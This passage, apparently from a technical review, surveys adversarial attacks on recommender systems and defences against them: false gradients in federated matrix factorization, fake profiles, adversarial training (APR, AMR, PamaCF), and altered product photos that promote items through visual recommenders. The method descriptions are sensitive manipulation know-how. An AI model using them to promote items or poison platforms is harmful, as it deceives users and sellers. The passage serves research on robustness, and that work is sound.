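Anelli and colleagues have ordinary updates in mind, not an intruder. An update could certainly move vectors by more than ε, but it is unlikely to move them in the worst direction. The perturbation moves each vector in the direction that increases the loss on the existing data, whereas retraining reduces the loss on mostly the same data. New ratings may move some vectors the wrong way, but these movements aren't coordinated across tens of thousands of users and items. Random noise is probably a better model of the harm an ordinary update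 might do, and at ε = 0.4 it reduced performance by only 1.6% on Gowalla. Neither study updated a model with new data to measure how far the vectors moved, or in which direction.

### Sending false updates to a federated recommender

A federated recommender lets users influence the item vectors much more directly than they could by submitting ratings. Each user's device keeps the user's ratings and the vector p_u, and a central server keeps the item vectors. In each round of training, the server sends out the item vectors, the devices compute gradients from their own data, and the server combines the gradients they return. The ratings never leave the device, which protects privacy but also prevents the server from checking a gradient against the ratings that supposedly produced it. A malicious participant can therefore send any numbers.

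In the two-item example, suppose the server sums the gradients it receives and applies a learning rate of 0.1. A participant who wants item j to outrank item i for user u uploads a gradient of length 1 for item j, pointing directly away from p_u. The server subtracts gradients, so q_j moves 0.1 in the direction of p_u and item j's score rises by 0.11, enough to overcome the margin of 0.1 if we ignore the other updates in that round. An honest gradient for item j from the user's own device would have length 0.53, so the false one is less than twice as long.

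This still differs from adding noise to a finished model because the attacker can't directly change other users' vectors, which stay on their devices. Honest participants also keep training, and their updates tend to undo the attacker's changes, so the attacker may have to keep sending false gradients.

The closest counterpart to He and colleagues' experiment is an attack that only tries to make the model worse. *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies such an attack on federated MF trained with the BPR loss. The attacker chooses gradients that keep the loss from falling. The constraint is on the proportion of malicious participants rather than on how far each vector moves.

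Zhang and colleagues prove that one participant can stop such a model from learning if the server averages the gradients. The participant adds up the honest gradients for each item and uploads the negative of that sum, so the average is zero and the item vector doesn't change. This requires knowing everyone else's gradients, which they assume for the worst case. They also design attacks for participants who know less.

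A common defence is to take the median of each gradient coordinate instead of the average, which works in ordinary federated learning as long as fewer than half the participants are malicious. Zhang and colleagues point out that this guarantee fails for most items in a recommender. A device sends useful gradients only for the items in its own data, so an unpopular item receives few honest updates, and a small group of attackers can send more false ones. In their data from Steam, the games platform, 97% of items have fewer than 200 interactions. If 5% of participants are malicious, each item can receive up to 197 false gradients, which is more than the number of honest ones for nearly all of those items.

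That calculation assumes that every malicious participant sends gradients for every item, which would look suspicious in a system where most people have tried only a few games. Zhang and colleagues therefore include versions of the attack that limit the number of items per participant. Spreading the attackers over different items would leave fewer of them to outweigh each item's honest users.

### Promoting an item to one group

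To promote an item to particular users, the attacker needs to know roughly where those users' vectors lie. *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (2025) describes several ways around this. FedRecAttack uses public behaviour, such as reviews and follows, to construct its malicious participants' vectors. PipAttack instead makes the target item's vector resemble those of popular items, and keeps its false gradients close to the original ones to escape detection. PIECK identifies the popular items from how their vectors change during training.

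An item that resembles popular ones gets recommended to everybody, which may attract attention. In *Spattack*, Yan, Qiao and colleagues (2025) instead target one group, such as older people who might buy health supplements. (Zhang and colleagues also call their attacks Spattack, but the methods are different.) The attacker picks a few items that suit the group, such as medicines and walking canes, and targets the users who have interacted with all of them.

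The attack then has two stages. In the first, a malicious participant invents a user who likes the chosen items and fits a vector for that user, holding the item vectors fixed. This requires no access to private data, because the server sends out the current item vectors in every round. The participant also fits a second vector to randomly chosen items, to represent everyone else. In the second stage, the participant computes and uploads the gradients that would raise the target item's score for the first invented user and lower it for the second.

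The basic version separates the groups poorly because their tastes overlap. Younger people also buy medicines, for example. Yan and colleagues therefore add a term to the loss that pushes the two kinds of invented user apart. They also add similar items to the list of chosen items, bring the target item's vector closer to theirs, and adjust the balance between promoting the item to one group and hiding it from the other during training.

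They measured success by the share of users with the target item in their top five, among those who hadn't already interacted with it. In their tests of older attacks on MovieLens 100K and Steam data, adding malicious participants raised this share both inside and outside the target group. They report that, on three datasets, their own method reached the target group with little effect on other users, even when only 0.1% of users were malicious. In MovieLens 100K, which has 943 users, that would be a single account.

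## Training a recommender against perturbed vectors

Along with their noise test, He and colleagues proposed repeatedly adding the calculated noise during training, so that the model learns to rank items correctly despite it. They call this Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR). In several studies, APR has made matrix factorization (MF) more accurate on ordinary data. Researchers also recommend it as a defence against fake profiles, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

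### The loss and the training loop

APR minimizes

L_BPR(Θ) + λ · L_BPR(Θ + Δ_adv)

The first term is the ordinary BPR loss. The second is the same loss after the worst-case noise has moved each vector by ε, and λ sets how much this term counts. The noise depends on the current vectors, so the method recomputes it at every step. For a single triple (u, i, j), a step works like this:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for the three vectors, and shift each vector by ε in the direction that raises the loss.
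2. Treat those shifts as fixed numbers, and compute the gradient of the two-part loss.
3. Take an ordinary descent step from the original vectors, and discard the shifts.

He and colleagues process 512 triples at a time, and each vector gets a single shift for the whole batch.

In the two-item example, with ε = 0.05, λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, one APR step widens the margin from 0.10 to 0.35, whereas an ordinary BPR step widens it to 0.22. The difference arises mostly because the APR loss counts the triple twice, not because of the noise. An ordinary step with double the learning rate would also reach 0.35.

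The noise matters more for triples that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Suppose the margin is 5, the user's vector has a length of 3, and the difference between the two item vectors has a length of 4. BPR gives this triple a weight of only 0.007, so the model has practically stopped learning from it. Noise with ε = 0.5 cuts the margin to about 0.2, and the perturbed copy of the triple gets a weight of 0.45. APR therefore keeps widening margins that BPR would barely change, until they are large enough to withstand the noise.

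Training starts with 1,000 epochs of plain BPR, after which the model has mostly converged. He et al. argue that the noise helps only once the model begins to overfit, since ordinary training is enough to improve it before then. They found that ε = 0.5 and λ = 1 worked well on all three of their datasets. APR behaved much like BPR when ε was below 0.1, and its accuracy fell sharply when ε was above 1.

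### Accuracy without any noise

Training against perturbed vectors beat BPR by an average of 11.2% across three datasets, measured by hit rate and nDCG over the top 50 and top 100 recommendations. The gain was about 6% on Pinterest, 11% on Yelp and 16% on Gowalla. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because the BPR model barely improved when He and colleagues continued training it past 1,000 epochs.

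APR helped more when the vectors were longer. APR with 32 numbers per vector beat BPR with 64 on all three datasets. He and colleagues take this as a sign that APR reduces overfitting, which is worse in larger models.

In *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2023) also found gains, with nDCG at 10 rising by 7% to 16% on four datasets. In the multi-step study, Anelli and colleagues found an increase of 3% on MovieLens 1M and 19% on LastFM. However, they trained their BPR model without the usual penalty on large parameters, so some of the LastFM gain may reflect a weak baseline.

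### How much noise the trained model tolerates

APR also made the vectors much less sensitive to the noise it trains against. On Gowalla, noise at ε = 0.5 reduced nDCG by 26.3% without APR and by 2.9% with it. At ε = 2, the reductions were 78.0% and 29.2%.

Some of this improvement may come from longer vectors. He et al. found that APR lengthens the vectors, which makes noise of a fixed size less harmful. They point out that scaling up all the vectors would not make a model more accurate, so APR must also do something more useful. But scaling would make the model look more robust. Doubling every vector quadruples each margin but only about doubles the effect of the noise, so the same recommendations would survive roughly twice as much noise.

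On Pinterest, the APR model lost 23.4% at ε = 2, and the BPR model lost 25.1% at ε = 1. APR's greater robustness could be due entirely to longer vectors if they were slightly more than twice the length of BPR's. On Gowalla, they would have to be more than three times as long. Because the test used the same absolute budgets for both models, it can't distinguish the effect of longer vectors from that of better-arranged ones.

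Noise built up over many steps still did serious damage. The table gives nDCG at 10 from Anelli and colleagues' experiments, with the multi-step results averaged over runs of different lengths:

| Dataset | Training | No noise | One step | Many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM | BPR | 0.2033 | 0.1216 | 0.0100 |
| LastFM | APR | 0.2421 | 0.2147 | 0.1030 |
| MovieLens 1M | BPR | 0.0447 | 0.0368 | 0.0172 |
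| MovieLens 1M | APR | 0.0462 | 0.0419 | 0.0231 |

On LastFM, the multi-step noise cut the BPR model's accuracy by 95% and the APR model's by 57%. The defence helped much less on MovieLens 1M, where the losses were 62% for BPR and 50% for APR. This is a harsh test because APR had trained against single steps of length 0.5, and the multi-step formulas let a vector move several times as far.

### Adversarially trained autoencoders

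*Adversarial Collaborative Auto-encoder for Top-N Recommendation* extends the method to a model that takes the user's click history as input. The paper first tested where noise did the most harm. On MovieLens 1M, the model without noise ranked the held-out film in the top five for 57.1% of users. Adversarial noise on the encoder's weights reduced this to 51.4%, and noise on the decoder's weights reduced it to 32.0%. Noise on the user's vector or on the hidden layer had little effect.

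The decoder has a row of weights for each item and multiplies it into that item's score, much as MF does with an item vector. Encoder noise passes through a sigmoid function first, which limits the damage. The training loss therefore adds separate noisy terms for the encoder and the decoder to the ordinary one, each with its own λ. Setting one λ to zero can prevent the combined noise from becoming too strong for training to overcome. As with APR, training starts from a converged model. The paper reports gains in accuracy and robustness, with a trade-off between them.

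A model that is robust to noise in its weights may still be vulnerable to an attacker who adds clicks to someone's history, because those clicks change the input instead.

### More recommendations for popular items

APR's gains in accuracy can come with less varied recommendations. In the LastFM experiment, with no noise added to the trained models, all users' top-ten lists together contained 6,220 different items under BPR but 3,847 under APR. On MovieLens 1M, the number fell from 2,247 to 1,486.

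*Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality* (Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2021) traces this to the way BPR draws its triples. The preferred item comes from the real interactions, which favour popular items, while the other item is drawn at random from the rest of the catalogue. In the paper's Amazon data, the most popular fifth of the items received 57% of the interactions. About 57 of every 100 triples therefore push one of these items up, and only about 20 push one down. For the remaining four-fifths of the items, about 43 triples push one up and about 80 push one down.

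Under BPR, this imbalance matters less as training goes on, because the weights shrink. After a few epochs on the Amazon data, more than 85% of triples had a weight below 0.01. APR makes the weights large again, as in the example with a margin of 5. Even after 100 epochs of APR, fewer than 10% of the perturbed triples had a weight below 0.1, so training kept pushing popular items up strongly.

The effect on the top 50 recommendations depended heavily on the dataset:

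| Dataset | Training | nDCG | Share of catalogue recommended | Recommendations from the less popular 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | BPR | 0.0656 | 99.4% | 35.4% |
| Amazon | APR | 0.0687 | 90.6% | 28.3% |
| MovieLens 100K | BPR | 0.1222 | 71.2% | 28.9% |
| MovieLens 100K | APR | 0.1260 | 71.2% | 28.4% |

The APR models in this table trained for 200 epochs, including 100 of BPR, while the BPR models trained for 100. The extra training is unlikely to explain the change on Amazon, since BPR was making only tiny updates by the end. In the LastFM and MovieLens 1M experiments, both models trained for 2,000 epochs, and APR still recommended about a third fewer items.

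Chen and colleagues found that APR improved accuracy on items with few interactions. This is compatible with APR recommending rare items less often, because a model can still choose better when it does recommend them. Their lowest group also included every item with fewer than 100 interactions, and the average item in their Gowalla data had only about 25, so the group contained many items that were fairly popular by the standards of the dataset.

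### Why does accuracy improve?

The accuracy tests added no noise to the finished model, so resistance to attack can't by itself explain the gains. He and colleagues regard the noisy term as a regularizer that discourages the model from fitting accidents in the training data. Unlike the usual penalty on large parameters, which shortens the vectors, APR lengthens them.

Chen and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. They first tried values of λ from 0.01 to 1,000, and also removed the plain BPR term altogether. Accuracy generally improved until λ reached about 100, and removing the plain term made no significant difference. Training can therefore minimize the worst-case loss alone, which they rewrite as

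L(Θ) + [ max L(Θ + Δ) − L(Θ) ]

where the maximum is over all changes Δ within the budget. The bracket measures sharpness, or how much the loss can rise if the vectors move a short distance. Minimizing the sum favours a wide, flat valley in the loss surface over a narrow one. Researchers already used this objective, called sharpness-aware minimization, to help neural networks do better on new data. New data shifts the loss surface slightly, and a small shift matters less on a flat valley floor.

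To check this, Chen and colleagues moved the trained vectors in a random direction and plotted the loss. The loss rose more steeply for BPR than for APR on all four datasets. But the theory concerns the worst direction, and random noise was already known to do little harm. Sharpness and robustness also both depend on the scale of the vectors.

They also cite a bound under which the expected loss on new data is at most the worst-case training loss plus a term that grows with the length of the parameter vectors. APR lowers the worst-case training loss but lengthens the vectors, which raises the other term, so the bound doesn't show that APR must improve accuracy.

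Their own method, SharpCF, is meant to find a flat minimum of the loss without calculating any noise. It penalizes changes in the scores of observed user–item pairs over the previous three epochs. On Amazon book data, nDCG at 10 was 0.0223 with BPR, 0.0259 with APR and 0.0294 with SharpCF. An epoch took 230 seconds with APR, which computes two gradients, and 129 seconds with SharpCF, almost the same as with BPR.

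SharpCF's results suggest that adversarial noise isn't necessary for the accuracy gain. They are weaker evidence that flatness explains the gain, because the derivation relies on several approximations and the penalty may help simply by slowing changes in the scores.

The change in weights suggests that APR may also help because it keeps learning from triples that BPR has nearly stopped using. This is compatible with the flatness explanation. Subtracting a fixed amount from every margin during BPR training, without adding noise, could test this. If that produced the same gain, the direction of the noise would not matter much.

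### Does it protect against fake profiles?

Fake profiles harm a matrix factorization (MF) model by moving its learned vectors, so a model that tolerates small movements in its vectors might also tolerate fake profiles. In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) try to prove that it does.

There is good reason to doubt that APR protects against fake profiles. They are part of the training data, and APR cannot distinguish them from real ones. If a fake user likes the target item, "this user prefers the target to item j" is a training triple like any other, and APR trains the model to preserve that preference under noise. It might therefore strengthen an attack. Fake profiles might also move the vectors by more than ε, and APR gives no guarantee even within ε, unlike the certified defences discussed later.

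Zhang and colleagues' proof uses a much simpler recommender with one item. Each user has a rating r of +1 (like) or −1 (dislike) and a random vector centred on r times an average vector common to all users. The item's vector starts as the average of the users' vectors, each multiplied by that user's rating. The model predicts a like if the inner product of the user's and item's vectors is positive, and its error is the probability of predicting the wrong sign. An attacker can add fake users with vectors of limited size.

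The theorems compare two models that have had the same ordinary training. One then gets another ordinary epoch, while the other gets an adversarial epoch with the same learning rate. If the average vector is long compared with the random variation, and if

ε < ‖u‖ / (ηλ)

where ‖u‖ is the length of the user's vector and η the learning rate, the adversarial epoch leaves a smaller error, with or without fake users. (The average vector has to satisfy the same limit.)

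The condition sets no minimum for ε, so the theorems also cover noise too small to matter. This suggests that the advantage comes from the extra loss term and not from the noise in it. The bounds on the improvement depend on the quantity

Ψ = (1 + λ) · C / (‖u‖ − ηλε)

where C is a constant for the epoch. Take ‖u‖ = 3, η = 0.05, λ = 1 and ε = 0.5, and hold C fixed. Adding the second loss term doubles Ψ, while the noise increases it by less than 1%. Much as in the two-item example, the adversarial model gains mostly by taking a larger step.

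The limit on ε is also far too loose to be useful in practice. It is 60 with these numbers, but He and colleagues saw accuracy fall sharply once ε exceeded 1.

**A different budget for each user.** In the formula, users with longer vectors can tolerate more noise, and more noise improves the bounds. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed PamaCF, which trains like APR but gives each user a separate budget:

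ε_u = ρ · σ( (‖u‖ − average length) / average length )

All users share one value of ρ, and σ is the same squeezing function as in BPR. With ρ = 0.9, a user whose vector has the average length gets a budget of 0.45, and one whose vector is twice as long gets 0.66. The budget grows more slowly than the vector, so short vectors still receive more noise relative to their length.

An experiment supports this idea better than the theorems do. Zhang and colleagues varied the noise for five users in a poisoned Gowalla dataset. As the noise increased, each user's recommendations improved up to a point and then quickly got worse, and that point differed between users.

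**The attacks.** Zhang and colleagues then tested MF models against four kinds of fake profile. Two came from the random and bandwagon templates, and two from the optimized attacks by Huang and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues. The attackers did not know the model's design or parameters. The target items were obscure and appeared in nobody's top 50 before the attack. The table shows the percentage of users who had a target in their top 50 afterwards, averaged over the targets:

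| Dataset | Attack | Plain MF | APR | SharpCF | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | Random | 0.148 | 0.201 | 0.204 | 0.070 |
| Gowalla | Bandwagon | 0.120 | 0.184 | 0.169 | 0.064 |
| Gowalla | Huang and colleagues | 0.201 | 0.034 | 0.303 | 0.021 |
| Gowalla | Tang and colleagues | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.350 | 0.079 |
| Yelp | Random | 0.035 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.010 |
| Yelp | Bandwagon | 0.073 | 0.057 | 0.072 | 0.028 |
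| Yelp | Huang and colleagues | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.226 | 0.135 |
| Yelp | Tang and colleagues | 0.153 | 0.098 | 0.152 | 0.045 |
| MIND (news) | Random | 0.032 | 0.083 | – | 0.012 |
| MIND (news) | Bandwagon | 0.169 | 0.068 | – | 0.016 |
| MIND (news) | Huang and colleagues | 0.023 | 0.008 | – | 0.000 |

APR did better than plain MF in seven of the eleven tests and worse in four, but many of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Among the tests where the reported ranges don't overlap, APR helped in three and hurt in one, the random attack on MIND. These results are weak evidence that robustness to noise in the vectors carries over to fake profiles.

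SharpCF weakens the claim further. It made recommendations more accurate on both Gowalla and Yelp, but more attacks succeeded on Gowalla and almost the same number succeeded on Yelp. Improving accuracy evidently doesn't necessarily protect the model from fake profiles.

PamaCF is the best evidence in favour of training against perturbed vectors. It did better than plain MF in all eleven tests, and the ranges overlap in only one. Compared with the best alternative in each test, including plain MF, it reduced the target's hit rate by an average of 49%. (The paper gives this average as 44.92% in one place and 49.92% in another.) But the attacks were weak, since the most successful one reached only a quarter of one percent of users on an undefended model. These results don't show how well PamaCF would resist an attack that reached half of users, as some did in Fang and colleagues' experiments.

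The accuracy results on poisoned data also provide little evidence about resistance. On Gowalla, APR was more accurate than plain MF after the random attack because it was already more accurate on clean data. APR's recall at 20 fell from 13.06% to 12.93%, while plain MF's fell from 11.35% to 11.31%.

The bias towards popular items could also explain some of the protection. The targets were obscure, and a model that recommends fewer obscure items will tend to recommend the targets less often too. This can't be the full explanation, because three of the four attacks on Gowalla succeeded slightly more often with APR. A useful check would compare each target with genuine items that have the same number of interactions after the attack. If the defence lowered the rankings of both equally, it would be penalizing rarity instead of resisting the attack.

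Researchers could also measure how far fake profiles move the vectors of real users and items by training a model with and without the profiles from the same starting point. They could then compare the movements with ε, after allowing for differences between ordinary training runs. If the movements were much larger than ε, there would be little reason to expect training against noise of size ε to protect the model.

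## Perturbing item images and their feature vectors

Sellers on a shopping site usually supply their own product photographs, so they can influence the scores of a recommender that uses those photographs. Researchers have perturbed both the pixels and the feature vector that a network computes from them, though a seller can directly change only the pixels.

### How a photograph enters the score

VBPR, He and McAuley's image-based model, scores item i for user u as

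ŷ_ui = p_u · q_i + θ_u · (E c_i)

where c_i is the image's feature vector (written f_i earlier). In most of the experiments below, c_i has 2,048 numbers, taken from just before the final layer of ResNet-50, a network trained to classify photographs.

Tang, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System*, use a simpler form with only one vector per user:

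ŷ_ui = p_u · (q_i + E c_i)

Tang and colleagues (not the Tang behind the fake-profile attacks) tried both forms and saw no significant difference. The item's full latent vector is now q_i + E c_i, where q_i comes from the people who interacted with the item and E c_i comes from its picture.

Adding Δ to the feature vector shifts the item's latent vector by EΔ and changes the score by exactly p_u · EΔ. With 64 latent factors, E maps a subspace of at least 1,984 of the 2,048 feature dimensions to zero, so changes within that subspace don't affect any user's score. A small change in the right direction can therefore affect the ranking more than a large change in the wrong one.

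If there are only three features and E has the rows (0.2, 0, 0.1) and (0, 0.4, 0), then for the earlier user with p_u = (1.0, 0.5), item j's score rises by 0.2 for each unit of the first feature, 0.2 for the second and 0.1 for the third. The best shift of length 1 is (0.67, 0.67, 0.33), which would raise the score by 0.3, from 0.9 to 1.2, and move item j past item i at 1.0. A shift of the same length that raises the first feature and lowers the second by the same amount leaves the score at 0.9.

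### A seller can't choose the features directly

A small pixel change δ changes the features by roughly Jδ, where J is the matrix of each feature's sensitivity to each pixel value. There may be no δ within the budget that produces the Δ an attacker wants. In the example, if small changes to the photograph could raise the first feature only by lowering the second equally, they would not change this user's score. Some values of Δ are impossible for any photograph. ResNet-50's features are averages of non-negative numbers, so no photograph produces a negative feature, but a researcher who edits c_i directly can subtract enough to make one negative.

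When designing the attack in *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2021) wanted a set of images that each changed a single feature. Finding such images was intractable because every pixel affects all the features and takes only whole-number values.

### Training against perturbed features

Tang and colleagues begin by perturbing pixels. VBPR had ranked an image that one Pinterest user had chosen above three that the user hadn't. The researchers then altered all four images with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.007, the same size as in the panda attack, and the chosen image no longer ranked first. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often such a small change would work.

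The defence Adversarial Multimedia Recommendation (AMR) trains on perturbed image features rather than perturbed pixels. The AMR paper gives two reasons for this choice. Training the image network along with the recommender could cause overfitting, because the network has many parameters and interaction data is sparse. It would also take much more computation, since every perturbation would require backpropagation through the whole network. The first problem is avoidable, because one could perturb the pixels and keep the image network fixed, but this would still require the extra computation.

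AMR trains like APR, except that it adds the noise to c_i instead of the user and item vectors. An epoch takes about three times as long as with VBPR.

To test robustness, Tang and colleagues added calculated noise of length ε to the features of the finished models. The table shows how much nDCG at 10 fell:

| Dataset | Training | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | VBPR | 4.2% | 11.9% | 31.8% |
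| Pinterest | AMR | 2.6% | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| Amazon (women's products) | VBPR | 8.7% | 30.4% | 67.7% |
| Amazon (women's products) | AMR | 1.4% | 5.3% | 20.2% |

The paper introduces these figures as the effect of perturbing "the original image", but its formula and the graph's caption both refer to image features, so the figures don't measure the effect of altering a photograph. AMR probably protected the Amazon model better than the Pinterest model because the best training budget was ε = 1 on Amazon, larger than any budget in the test, but only 0.1 on Pinterest.

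AMR also improved accuracy on unperturbed images, raising nDCG at 10 by about 6% on Pinterest and 5% on Amazon. On Pinterest, its hit rate at 10 was 74% higher than VBPR's for images with no interactions in the training data, compared with 6% higher for the other images. This makes sense because AMR trains the part of the model that converts images into latent factors, and the model can rely only on that part for new items.

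### Making sandals look like running shoes

The first attacks on the photographs themselves borrowed a goal from image classification. TAaMR (Di Noia, Malitesta and Merra, 2020) alters the pictures of products in a seldom recommended category until the image network classifies them as a more popular category. The aim is to make the recommender treat the products as if they belonged to the popular category.

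Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders*, tested this idea on 7,371 men's products from Amazon. They altered pictures of sandals so that ResNet-50 would classify them as running shoes, then retrained the recommender on the altered pictures. The attacker knows the image network completely and can replace pictures on the platform's servers, which is more access than a seller has.

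The table gives results for VBPR. Perturbation budgets are in pixel-value steps on the 8-bit scale. The Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searches for a small change just large enough to flip the label.

| Attack | Pictures given the wrong label | Mean squared change per feature | Sandals in a user's top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.64 |
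| Single-step, ε = 8 | 87% | 0.036 | 0.61 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 89% | 0.021 | 0.60 |
| Multi-step, ε = 4 | 97% | 0.037 | 1.09 |
| Multi-step, ε = 8 | 100% | 0.135 | 1.57 |

(The paper defines the last measure as a share of the list, but its values grow with the length of the list, as counts would.)

Two of the attacks fooled the classifier on nearly nine in ten pictures but didn't promote the sandals at all. Anelli and colleagues conclude that the effect on recommendations depends on how far the features move, not on whether the label changes. The direction must matter too, as the formula for EΔ implies. The single-step attack at ε = 8 and the multi-step attack at ε = 4 changed the features by almost the same amount, yet only the second promoted the sandals. VBPR's score doesn't use the classifier's label, so an attacker who aims for a label moves the features in a useful direction only by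 chance.

### Attacking the ranking directly

Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, tried to raise the rank of a single new item without using a classifier. They describe three attackers, each with less knowledge than the last.

The insider knows the image network and every user's vector, and changes the pixels to raise the item's total predicted score across users. For VBPR, this means maximizing the sum over users of θ_u · E c_i, where c_i is computed from the altered image. The paper describes this attacker as not very realistic and uses the case as an upper bound.

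The expert attacker knows only the image network, which is often publicly available. They pick a "hook", a product that visibly sells well, and alter the new item's picture until its features are close to the hook's. The hooks were a pair of Levi's 501 jeans on Amazon and a grey coat on Tradesy.com, a second-hand clothing site.

The third attacker knows nothing about the system and adds the hook item to the product photograph. In the tested version, a shoe seller pastes in a small picture of the jeans with the words "match your jeans". The attack adds no noise that would degrade the image.

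The test imitates a two-stage system. For each user, a BPR model picks 1,000 suitable items, and a visual model then ranks them together with the new item and one item that the user really chose. Besides VBPR, the visual models included DVBPR, which trains its own image network for recommendation. The pixel budget was large, at ε = 32 steps, or about an eighth of the range. The table shows the share of users with the new item in their top five, averaged over 1,000 new items:

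| Attack | Amazon Men, VBPR | Amazon Men, DVBPR | Tradesy, VBPR | Tradesy, DVBPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17% | 0.10% | 0.22% | 0.11% |
| Insider | 26.8% | 72.1% | 7.8% | 27.1% |
| Expert | 1.5% | 6.5% | 0.48% | 3.8% |
| Pasted-in hook | 0.27% | 1.8% | 0.48% | 0.05% |

An item placed at random among the 1,002 would reach the top five for 0.5% of users, so on Tradesy with VBPR, the expert attack raised new items from well below chance to about chance. On Amazon with DVBPR, pasting in the jeans reached nearly 600 more of the 34,244 users, a good result for a few minutes' work. The same method backfired on Tradesy with DVBPR. Liu and Larson point out that the coat was a poor hook there because it seldom reached the top five.

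The first two attackers can both compute gradients through the image network, but only the insider knows the directions of the users' vectors. This difference again explains most of the gap between them.

Smaller budgets gave mixed results in a test with 100 of the new items. Against VBPR on Amazon, the insider still reached 29% of users at ε = 4, compared with 36% at ε = 32. The expert needed a larger budget, and at ε = 4 did slightly worse than no attack. Against DVBPR, even the insider reached only 0.5% of users at ε = 4.

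Liu and Larson also ran TAaMR's category attack in this setting, using single-step and multi-step perturbations against three visual models on both datasets. The new item's hit rate fell in seven of the twelve combinations. The largest rise was 1.8 percentage points, against VBPR on Tradesy, where the expert attack gained only 0.3.

### Working from the rankings alone

An outside seller wouldn't know the users' vectors or E. Cohen and colleagues showed how to estimate the useful direction by uploading slightly different pictures and watching what happens to the product's score or rank. They split the gradient with the chain rule:

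∂s/∂x = (∂s/∂c) · (∂c/∂x)

where s is the score, x the pixels and c the features. The attacker is assumed to know the image network, so backpropagation gives the second factor. "Black-box" here describes only the recommender.

To estimate the first factor, the attacker makes a batch of tiny random changes to the picture, computes how each one changes the features, and uploads each altered picture to see how the score responds. Each upload gives one linear equation. An exact solution for 2,048 features needs 2,048 uploads, but the attack uses 32 and chooses the smallest solution that fits the resulting equations. The attack worked better with fewer uploads and failed with all 2,048, apparently because the exact solution overfitted that batch of changes.

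If the site shows only a ranking, the attacker replaces the score with 1 − r/N, where r is the product's rank and N the number of products. This assumes the score falls evenly from the top of the list to the bottom. The approximation is crude, but it only has to hold over a short stretch of the list because the pictures differ so little.

Each step then changes every pixel value by at most one level. Cohen and colleagues stopped after 20 steps because the noise became noticeable beyond that, mostly against white backgrounds. At 32 uploads per step, the attack takes 640 uploads for one product.

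They first attacked the recommendations of particular users. The attacker has to know such a user's purchase history and create an account with the same history, so that its rankings show what the real user would see. The table gives the share of 100 random user–product pairs in which the product reached the top 20 of VBPR's full ranking, where almost none had been before:

| What the attacker can see | Clothing (455,412 products) | Electronics (224,852 products) |
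|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters | 91% | 60% |
| The score | 58% | 27% |
| The full ranking | 53% | 27% |
| The top 1% of the ranking | 23% | 50% |

The last figure for electronics is odd, since an attacker who sees less shouldn't do better. That version of the attack first takes extra steps on a helper account, which may partly explain the result.

Adding images raised the electronics recommender's AUC by only 2%, compared with 23% for clothing. Each image may also count for less in newer multimodal recommenders, which combine images with text and other data, but the electronics results suggest that perturbing images can be effective even when they add little to accuracy.

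Promoting a product to everyone was much harder because one picture has to suit users with different tastes, and raising the score for one user often lowered it for others. An attacker who saw only the top 1% of the rankings reached about 1.6% of users.

Cohen and colleagues also replaced the product's photograph with that of the most popular item in its category. This moved products up by thousands of places but put almost none in a top 20. The pasted-in jeans did better in the other study partly because the new item was ranked against only about 1,000 others instead of a whole catalogue.

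The attack's obvious weakness is that it needs 640 uploads, and a platform could limit how often a seller changes a picture. But VBPR's score is linear in the features, so ∂s/∂c is the same at every step for a given user. An attacker who guessed this could reuse earlier measurements and would probably need far fewer uploads.

### Why new items are the most exposed

A new item has no ratings from which to learn q_i. Tang and colleagues set it to zero for such items, which leaves

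ŷ_ui = p_u · E c_i

so the picture decides the item's whole position. For an established item, a false picture adds the same amount, p_u · EΔ, but it has to outweigh whatever the model has learned from real behaviour. If people ignore the item, retraining can also adjust q_i to cancel the shift. For a new item, nothing pulls the other way until the system has shown it to enough people. By then the attack may have won it genuine clicks, and those will raise q_i.

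Liu and Larson suggest that a platform could stop sellers from changing a picture once the item has begun to collect interactions. This would block late attacks and repeated uploads, but not an attack through the item's first picture. The problem is worst on second-hand sites, where many items are unique and stay new until they sell. New items are also common in research data, making up 46% of the test items in Tang and colleagues' Amazon experiment and 53% in their Pinterest experiment.

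### Does hardening the image network help?

Since the attack passes through the image network, one defence is to use a network that resists it. Anelli and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with two hardened versions, one trained with standard adversarial training and the other with free adversarial training, which needs less computation. Both made the labels much harder to change. On the men's products, the multi-step attack at ε = 8 flipped every label with the original network, but only 24% and 21% with the two hardened versions, respectively.

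The effect on VBPR's recommendations was less clear. The table shows the average number of products from the promoted category in a user's top 20, before and after that attack:

| Promoted category | Ordinary network | Adversarial training | Free adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandals (Amazon Men) | 0.64 → 1.57 | 0.30 → 0.62 | 0.37 → 0.61 |
| T-shirts (Amazon Women) | 0.44 → 1.45 | 0.51 → 0.64 | 0.34 → 0.61 |

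They conclude that hardening doesn't guarantee protection, because the category still gained. But after the attack, users saw fewer than half as many of the promoted products with the hardened network as with the ordinary one, so "inefficacy" seems too strong a word for hardening's effect against this attack.

It is also doubtful that the altered pictures caused the remaining gains. With the adversarially trained network, the weakest attack on the sandals changed the features by only about an eighth as much as the attack in the table, measured by mean squared change, yet the count still rose to 0.60. When AMR used this network, the number of different products across all users' top 20 lists rose from 224 before the attack to 1,496 after it, which a few altered pictures of sandals can hardly explain. Each "after" figure comes from a newly trained recommender, so differences between training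 runs may account for much of the change. Retraining on the clean pictures a second time would have shown how much.

### AMR against altered photographs

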